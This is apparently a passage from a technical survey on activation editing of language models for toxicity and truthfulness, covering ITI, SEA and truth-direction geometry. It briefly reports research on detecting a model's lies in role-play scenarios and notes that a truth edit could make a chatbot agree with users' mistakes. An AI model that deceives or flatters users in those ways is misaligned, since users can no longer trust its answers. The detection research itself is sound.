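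| Sun and colleagues | Single heads and neurons | 1 per component | Grid of budgets | Benchmarks |

Sun and colleagues come closest to a joint test, since their grid search varies both the strength of the edit and how they split it between attention heads and neurons. They check each setting on 20 simple prompts and discard any that makes the model repeat itself or write nonsense. But they use a rank-1 edit for every component. Uppaal and colleagues compared ranks but report results only for the ones they chose. The published figures therefore don't show whether upper layers tolerate a higher rank than middle ones, or whether a partial projection of rank 10 does less harm than a full projection of rank 2 for the same reduction in toxicity.

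## Why truthfulness resists a single linear map when toxicity often yields to one

Closed-form edits such as ProFS and Linear AcT have substantially reduced toxicity with little loss of fluency or capability. Edits for truthfulness have been less consistent, raising scores by anywhere from a tenth of a point to more than 30 points. The edits with the largest gains also did several times as much damage to the models' predictions of ordinary text.

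### Shifting attention heads towards true answers

Inference-time intervention (ITI) has appeared so far only as a comparison method. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed it after noticing a gap in LLaMA 7B. A classifier that read the model's activations could label answers as true or false with an accuracy about 40 points higher than the rate at which the model wrote true answers. They concluded that the model often has the right answer available but writes a wrong one. (The gap looks larger than it is, because a classifier with two labels gets half of them right by guessing.)

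ITI takes four steps:

1. Join each TruthfulQA question to one of its answers, run the text through the model and record the output of every attention head at the last token. This gives 5,918 examples, each with a label of true or false.
2. Train a linear classifier on each head's outputs and keep the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers. The best one reached 83.3 per cent, while many did no better than chance.
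3. For each of these heads, compute a direction θ, which is either the classifier's weight vector or the difference between the mean outputs for true and false answers.
4. During generation, add ασθ to the head's output at every token, where σ is the standard deviation of the outputs along θ and α is the edit strength, usually 15 or 20.

ITI's shifts within a layer add up to one constant vector, which can be added to the layer's bias. If the difference of means gives the direction of each shift, only the choice of heads requires training.

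The table shows results with the difference of means. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA 7B trained to follow instructions. A judge model classified each written answer as true or not and as informative or not, and the second column is the product of the two rates. Log-loss and KL divergence from the unedited model's predictions are measured on web text.

| Model | True (%) | True × informative (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Rise in log-loss, nats per token | KL divergence |
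|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6 → 45.1 | 30.5 → 42.3 | 25.7 → 28.8 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 | 0.73 | 1.41 |

A fixed vector doubled the share of true answers in Alpaca, so a linear edit can sometimes improve truthfulness. But log-loss rose three to eight times as much as it did with ProFS in GPT-2. The multiple-choice gains were much smaller, at 3 to 6 points, which suggests that the edit changed how the models answer more than which answer they give the highest probability. In Vicuna, the share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 per cent. At higher strengths, LLaMA replied "I have no comment" more often, and its combined score rose and then fell.

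When each method could use only 5 per cent of the questions, putting example answers in the prompt also worked better than ITI, raising LLaMA's combined score to 49.5 compared with 43.5. Using both gave 51.4.

### Spectral Editing of Activations

A second method, SEA, uses projections that aim to keep the parts of an activation that vary with truthful answers and discard those that vary with hallucinated ones. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* and computed the edit from HaluEval, a dataset that gives a factual and a hallucinated answer to each question.

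For question i, let h_i be an MLP's output at the last token of the question alone, h_i⁺ its output after the factual answer and h_i⁻ its output after the hallucinated one. SEA computes two cross-covariance matrices, which record how the numbers in one vector vary with the numbers in another:

Ω₊ = (1/n) Σ h_i h_i⁺ᵀ and Ω₋ = (1/n) Σ h_i h_i⁻ᵀ.

Singular value decomposition of Ω₊ gives directions in h, ordered by how strongly they vary with the factual answers. SEA keeps the top ones, enough to account for a share K of the squared singular values, and P₊ projects onto them. From Ω₋ it discards the top directions by the same rule, and P₋ projects onto the rest. During generation, the edit replaces an MLP output z with

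(P₊ + P₋)z,

then rescales each number so that its typical size over the whole text stays the same.

If the two matrices have the same singular vectors, four things can happen to a direction:

| What the direction varies with | Kept by P₊ | Kept by P₋ | Result before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of answer | Yes | No | Unchanged |
| Neither kind | No | Yes | Unchanged |
| Factual answers only | Yes | Yes | Doubled |
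| Hallucinated answers only | No | No | Removed |

SEA therefore changes only what distinguishes the two kinds of answer. If factual and hallucinated answers vary with the question in nearly the same way, P₊ + P₋ is close to the identity matrix and the edit does almost nothing. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) classes SEA as an operator on the current activation, unlike methods that only filter a fixed steering vector. The rescaling depends on all the tokens in the text, so SEA doesn't fold exactly into the weights.

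The sum is also needed to avoid damaging the model. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, using P₊ alone lowered multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 37.0 to 26.6 per cent, even with K set to 99.8 per cent. Accuracy evidently depends on the directions outside that share.

Qiu and colleagues also built a non-linear version, which applies a function φ to each number, edits the result as above and then applies an approximate inverse of φ. The table shows percentage-point changes in accuracy for the chat or instruction-tuned versions of six models. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes in which the accompanying passage supplies the right answer.

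| Model | TruthfulQA, linear | BBQ, linear | BBQ, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | +2.5 | +0.8 | +13.2 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | +0.3 | +0.2 | +7.5 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | +0.1 | +0.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma 2B | +0.3 | +0.1 | +2.7 |
| Gemma 7B | +0.8 | −0.2 | +3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.6 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the linear edit corrected a net one to seven answers in each model other than LLaMA-2 7B. Even in that model, the share of written answers that were both true and informative rose only from 33.3 to 33.7 per cent. The edit did affect something relevant to truth, since reversing it lowered the model's multiple-choice accuracy to 35.1 per cent. It also did little harm, lowering scores by at most 0.7 points on any of five tests of knowledge and reasoning.

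(Qiu and colleagues quote a slowdown of only 3.67 per cent alongside their best score, but that figure belongs to a weaker setting. The best setting took 21 per cent longer than the unedited model.)

The non-linear edit improved the bias results far more, but it also did far more damage to other capabilities. LLaMA-2 7B's score on Natural Questions fell from 22.8 to 14.9 per cent, and its accuracy on HellaSwag fell by nearly 6 points. Qiu and colleagues attribute the losses to information that φ destroys. The best-performing φ, exp(−z²/2α²) with α constant, gives 3 and −3 the same value, so no inverse can recover the sign.

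They suggest that the linear edit fails on bias because biased and unbiased answers aren't linearly separable in the activations, whereas hallucinated and factual ones largely are. If so, a linear edit should work well for truthfulness, yet in five of the six models it did almost as little for truthfulness as for bias. Their comparison of models doesn't include a non-linear edit for truthfulness, so it can't show whether one would help.

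### Why toxicity is an easier target

Much of what counts as toxic consists of particular words. The top directions that ProFS removes favour swear words and insults. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced such words to individual neurons in GPT-2 medium's MLP layers. Each neuron i has a key vector k_i, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a value vector v_i, which it writes to the residual stream. The layer's output is the sum

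MLP(h) = Σ m_i v_i, with m_i = σ(k_i · h),

where σ is a non-linear function. Ignoring later layers and normalisation, the term m_i v_i multiplies the relative probability of each word w by exp(m_i e_w · v_i), where e_w is the word's output vector. The product e_w · v_i is the same for every prompt, so a value vector that favours insults favours them everywhere.

To find the toxic value vectors, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on about 560,000 online comments with toxicity labels. They then picked the 128 value vectors most similar to the classifier's direction, out of nearly 100,000. Many of these make swear words more likely, and others do the same for words such as "idiots", "arrogant" and "disgrace". They subtracted a single vector from the activations at the last layer and measured toxicity on the 1,199 prompts that Uppaal and colleagues also used.

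| Vector subtracted | Toxicity | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Change, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.70 | – |
| Classifier direction | 0.245 | 23.56 | +0.08 |
| One value vector from layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 | +0.07 |
| First singular vector of the 128 | 0.268 | 23.48 | +0.08 |
| None, after DPO training | 0.208 | 23.34 | +0.07 |

Subtracting one neuron's output vector reduced toxicity by a third. Editing a few vectors also restored toxicity after DPO training, which had left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged and mostly kept the model from activating them. When Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of the matching key vectors by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458.

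Toxicity is also easier to reduce because the task is to remove unwanted words. Suppose a model gives a swear word a probability of 50 per cent and divides the rest among harmless words. Suppressing the swear word guarantees that the next word is harmless. Now suppose the model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 50 per cent, Canberra 30 and Melbourne 20. Suppressing "Sydney" raises Canberra only to 60 per cent, so the model still answers wrongly 40 per cent of the time. The same suppression would also spoil the answer to a question about Australia's largest city. No list of words is false in every context, so suppressing a fixed list, which works for toxicity, does not work for truthfulness.

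This advantage applies only to toxicity that depends on vocabulary. Given the prompt "So I'm starting to think she's full of", the unedited GPT-2 continued with a swear word. Subtracting the layer-19 value vector changed the continuation to "it". The sentence is still an insult, so the edit can leave implied toxicity in place, and an automatic scorer that relies on offensive words may rate the result as harmless.

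*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to the idea that toxicity is always linear. The researchers looked for a toxicity direction using ToxiGen, a set of toxic and benign statements about minority groups, designed to include implicit hate speech. Projecting out one candidate direction made the output unintelligible. Projecting out the difference of means stopped outright refusals, but the model still did not write toxic text. The success with swear words may therefore not carry over to implied toxicity. The experiment doesn't rule out reducing implied toxicity with a linear edit, because it tried to make models produce toxicity, which is harder than suppressing it.

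Truthfulness may be harder to edit than toxicity for three reasons. Capturing truth may require more than one direction. A direction that can be used to detect true statements may not make a model generate them. And no edit can supply knowledge that the model lacks.

### Negation and the need for a second direction

A classifier trained on plain statements such as "Paris is in France" often fails on statements with "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with a simple model of the activation for a statement:

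a = μ + τt_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form. The label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for one negated with "not". The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both forms. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

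A steering vector computed from affirmative statements alone points along t_G + t_P, whereas negated statements become true along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two vectors is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

If t_P is longer than t_G, the result is negative and the vector pushes negated statements the wrong way.

In this example, t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 2) and μ = 0. The difference of means is (2, 4) for affirmative statements. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, it is (2, 0) because the contributions of t_P cancel. The table gives each activation's score along the truth direction for its statement's form (affirmative or negated), and a positive score means true.

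| Statement | Activation | Score before | After adding (2, 4) | After adding (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −2) | −5 | 5 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −2) | 5 | −1 | 7 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | −5 | −11 | −3 |

The affirmative vector corrects "Paris is in Japan" but turns the true statement "Paris is not in Japan" into a false one. The balanced vector moves every statement in the right direction, but not far enough. It would need a length of 5 to bring a false statement to the boundary, while a vector suited to the statement's form would need only 2.2. If damage grows with the square of the length, the balanced vector would do about five times as much damage as the suited one.

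Negation prevents a single short vector from working, but it does not rule out every linear map. An affine edit could do better than any fixed vector if the activation also encodes whether the statement is affirmative or negated, and Bürger and colleagues did find a direction that separates the two. If p, which marks this form, is a third number in the activation, an edit could set the first number to 1 and the second to 2p, the correct pattern for a true statement in either form.

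Bürger and colleagues fitted their model to statements on six topics, mainly using layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. The two directions together accounted for more than 60 per cent of the truth-related variation. Adding statements with "and" or "or", or German translations, revealed no important third direction. They found similar results in several other models, but used the directions only for detection, not to edit a model.

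The second direction may matter only in some layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10 per cent. Because variation grows with squared length, t_P was roughly twice as long as t_G, as in the example. The two were about equal at layer 12, and t_G dominated by the middle layers. Classifiers trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards, but those trained at middle layers ranked them well. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing.

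Another limit is that the truth direction appeared at different layers for different tasks. For simple facts, it appeared in the early to middle layers. It appeared much later for arithmetic such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and for claims about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. The counting tasks used the same kind of knowledge about cities as the simple ones, so missing facts can't explain the difference. A truthfulness edit at one layer may therefore act at the right point for a fact but too early for a calculation. Instructing the model to judge correctness also changed the directions.

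Truth can also have several directions that each affect the output. Yu and colleagues used gradient training to find sets of up to five perpendicular directions. Any mixture of the directions in a set, with non-negative weights, should control whether a model answers "Yes" or "No" to a factual statement. In Qwen2.5-7B, every mixture they sampled from the five directions switched the answers. In Gemma-2-2B, the average success rate fell from 100 per cent with two directions to 27 per cent with five.

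A single difference-of-means direction switched between 98.6 and 100 per cent of answers in all five models, so an edit doesn't necessarily need several directions. The extra directions are also less informative than they look, because the search procedure probably forced all but one of them to be perpendicular to the difference of means. Yu and colleagues report that the cosines between these directions and the difference of means are about a billionth, whereas unrelated directions in Gemma-2-9B would typically have a cosine of about 0.017.

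### Reading truth and writing it

The ITI experiments compare directions in LLaMA 7B, each at its best strength. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds a direction from pairs of answers without using their labels.

| Direction | True × informative (%) | Rise in log-loss, nats per token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | – | – |
| Random | 31.2 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 33.4 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
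| Classifier weights | 34.8 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 42.3 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The classifier's direction is chosen to best separate true from false answers, but it raised the score by only 4 points, while the difference of means raised it by 12. The difference of means also did more damage, but it would probably still be the better choice if scaled down to a 4-point gain. Its KL divergence would then fall to about 0.04, assuming that gain grows linearly with edit strength and KL divergence grows quadratically.

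The direction that best classifies statements as true or false can differ from the difference between the class means. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is the truth label, +1 or −1, plus a topic value t, and the second is t alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the label exactly, so the ideal classifier uses the direction (1, −1). The class means differ only in the first number, so their difference is (2, 0). An edit along (1, −1) would also change the second number, which depends only on the topic.

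The same example casts doubt on one argument for several truth directions. Li and colleagues trained a second classifier at right angles to the first, and it still beat chance, which they took as evidence that truth occupies a subspace. In the example, a classifier along (1, 1) would also beat chance, although the classes differ in only one number. The negation results are better evidence because the sign reverses in them.

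The truth of a statement that a model reads is also different from the truth of what it then writes. Poulis and colleagues treat these as separate research questions. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, adding the truth direction while a model read a false statement made it answer "Yes". The edit made the statement look true to the model, so its answer became less truthful. The same edit could make a chatbot agree with a user's mistake.

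Those experiments also can't distinguish truth from agreement. To pass the tests, a direction had to turn "No" into "Yes" for false statements when added, and "Yes" into "No" for true ones when removed. A direction that meant "say yes" would pass both tests. Asking the model whether each statement is false would separate the two, because adding a truth direction should then produce "No". Removing the directions changed the model's output on 200 ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of only 0.03 to 0.05, but this small change doesn't show whether they represent truth or agreement.

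ITI partly avoids the mismatch because its examples are answers rather than statements for the model to judge. But it records activations at the end of a complete answer and starts applying the shift before the first word of a new one. No answer exists yet at that point, so the vector can work only by making some kinds of answer more likely.

### Knowledge that the model lacks

An edit replaces an activation h with some function of h. If a model has the same activations for two questions with different answers, any edit, linear or non-linear, gives both the same result, and at least one answer will be wrong. A vector might help the later layers retrieve a fact they already store, but it can't encode the thousands of unrelated facts users might ask about. Bas and Novak gave a similar explanation for why steering imitated public figures so poorly.

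A good edit can still improve answers to questions the model can already answer. Qiu and colleagues had the unedited LLaMA-2-7B-Chat write three answers to each TruthfulQA question. Keeping the best of the three raised the share of true and informative answers from 33 to 50 per cent. So the model could answer at least another sixth of the questions well, even if some of these answers were lucky guesses. With SEA, the best of three reached 51 per cent, so the edit gave the model few new good answers. It also did little to make the existing ones more likely on the first attempt.

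When the model doesn't know the answer, the only truthful response is to say so. In an example from Li and colleagues, LLaMA had invented an answer to a question whose reference answer is "I have no comment". A vector can encourage that reply because the reply is the same for every question, but the vector also applies to questions the model could have answered. One variant of ITI shifted the individual activation values that best predicted truth instead of whole attention heads. The share of true answers reached 55 per cent, the highest of the variants, but only about 71 per cent of answers were informative, and log-loss rose by 1.85 nats per token.

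### What TruthfulQA measures

Most truthfulness figures come from a single benchmark, TruthfulQA, which consists of questions written to elicit common misconceptions, in categories such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes. Li and colleagues stress that it covers only one aspect of truth. Models often get these questions wrong by repeating what people say, so a general shift towards caution or scepticism could improve many answers at once. This makes TruthfulQA a relatively favourable test for a fixed vector, since wrong dates and arithmetic mistakes have no such common cause.

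The score also depends heavily on the set-up. Pham and Nguyen measured multiple-choice accuracy of 29.6 per cent for the unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat on half of the questions. Qiu and colleagues measured 37.0 per cent for the same model, probably in part because their prompt included examples. This difference is three times the gain from SEA. Li and colleagues computed ITI from some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others, while Qiu and colleagues computed SEA from a different dataset. ITI's larger gains may therefore reflect a closer match between the examples used to compute the edit and the questions used to test it.

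Results on other benchmarks are mixed. With the vectors from TruthfulQA, LLaMA 7B's accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions, from 89.6 to 91.1 on TriviaQA and from 35.7 to 40.2 on MMLU. The first two tests only required the model to prefer the right answer to a plausible false one written by GPT-4, so the gains don't show that it could produce more facts. The gain on MMLU is harder to dismiss, though it contrasts with the 16-point loss under one honesty edit in Llama-3.3-70B. That edit had a different target, since it was meant to make the model admit a mistake described in its prompt, not recall a fact.

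### The case for one well-estimated direction

These difficulties might come mainly from poor estimates of a direction that does exist. For a balanced set of affirmative and negated statements, the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues is half the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements, after subtracting the average activation for each topic and form. A difference of means is therefore enough to compute it, given better examples.

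The direction also works well outside the data used to compute it. Bürger and colleagues combined it with the polarity direction in a classifier, which they trained only on simple factual statements and tested on role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent who hides a termite problem from a buyer. The classifier distinguished the model's lies from its honest replies with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for the plain difference of means and 79 per cent for logistic regression. On new topics, however, logistic regression had done slightly better than the other two methods. More varied training data also helps. Poulis and colleagues describe earlier work in which truth classifiers generalised poorly when trained on a single task and better when trained on more than 40 datasets.

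Better estimation would probably fix the errors with negation, especially in the middle layers, where the general direction dominates. Poor estimation might also explain some failures of existing edits, such as Raj's hallucination vectors, which made models hallucinate slightly more whichever direction they were applied in. Better estimation is less likely to help with calculations, because Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions become unreliable when the model has to compute and store intermediate results.

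However, all the evidence for a general direction concerns detection, and both AxBench and the ITI experiments include directions that detect a property well but produce it poorly. Even a perfect estimate of whether a statement is true would not specify what the model should write in place of a false one.
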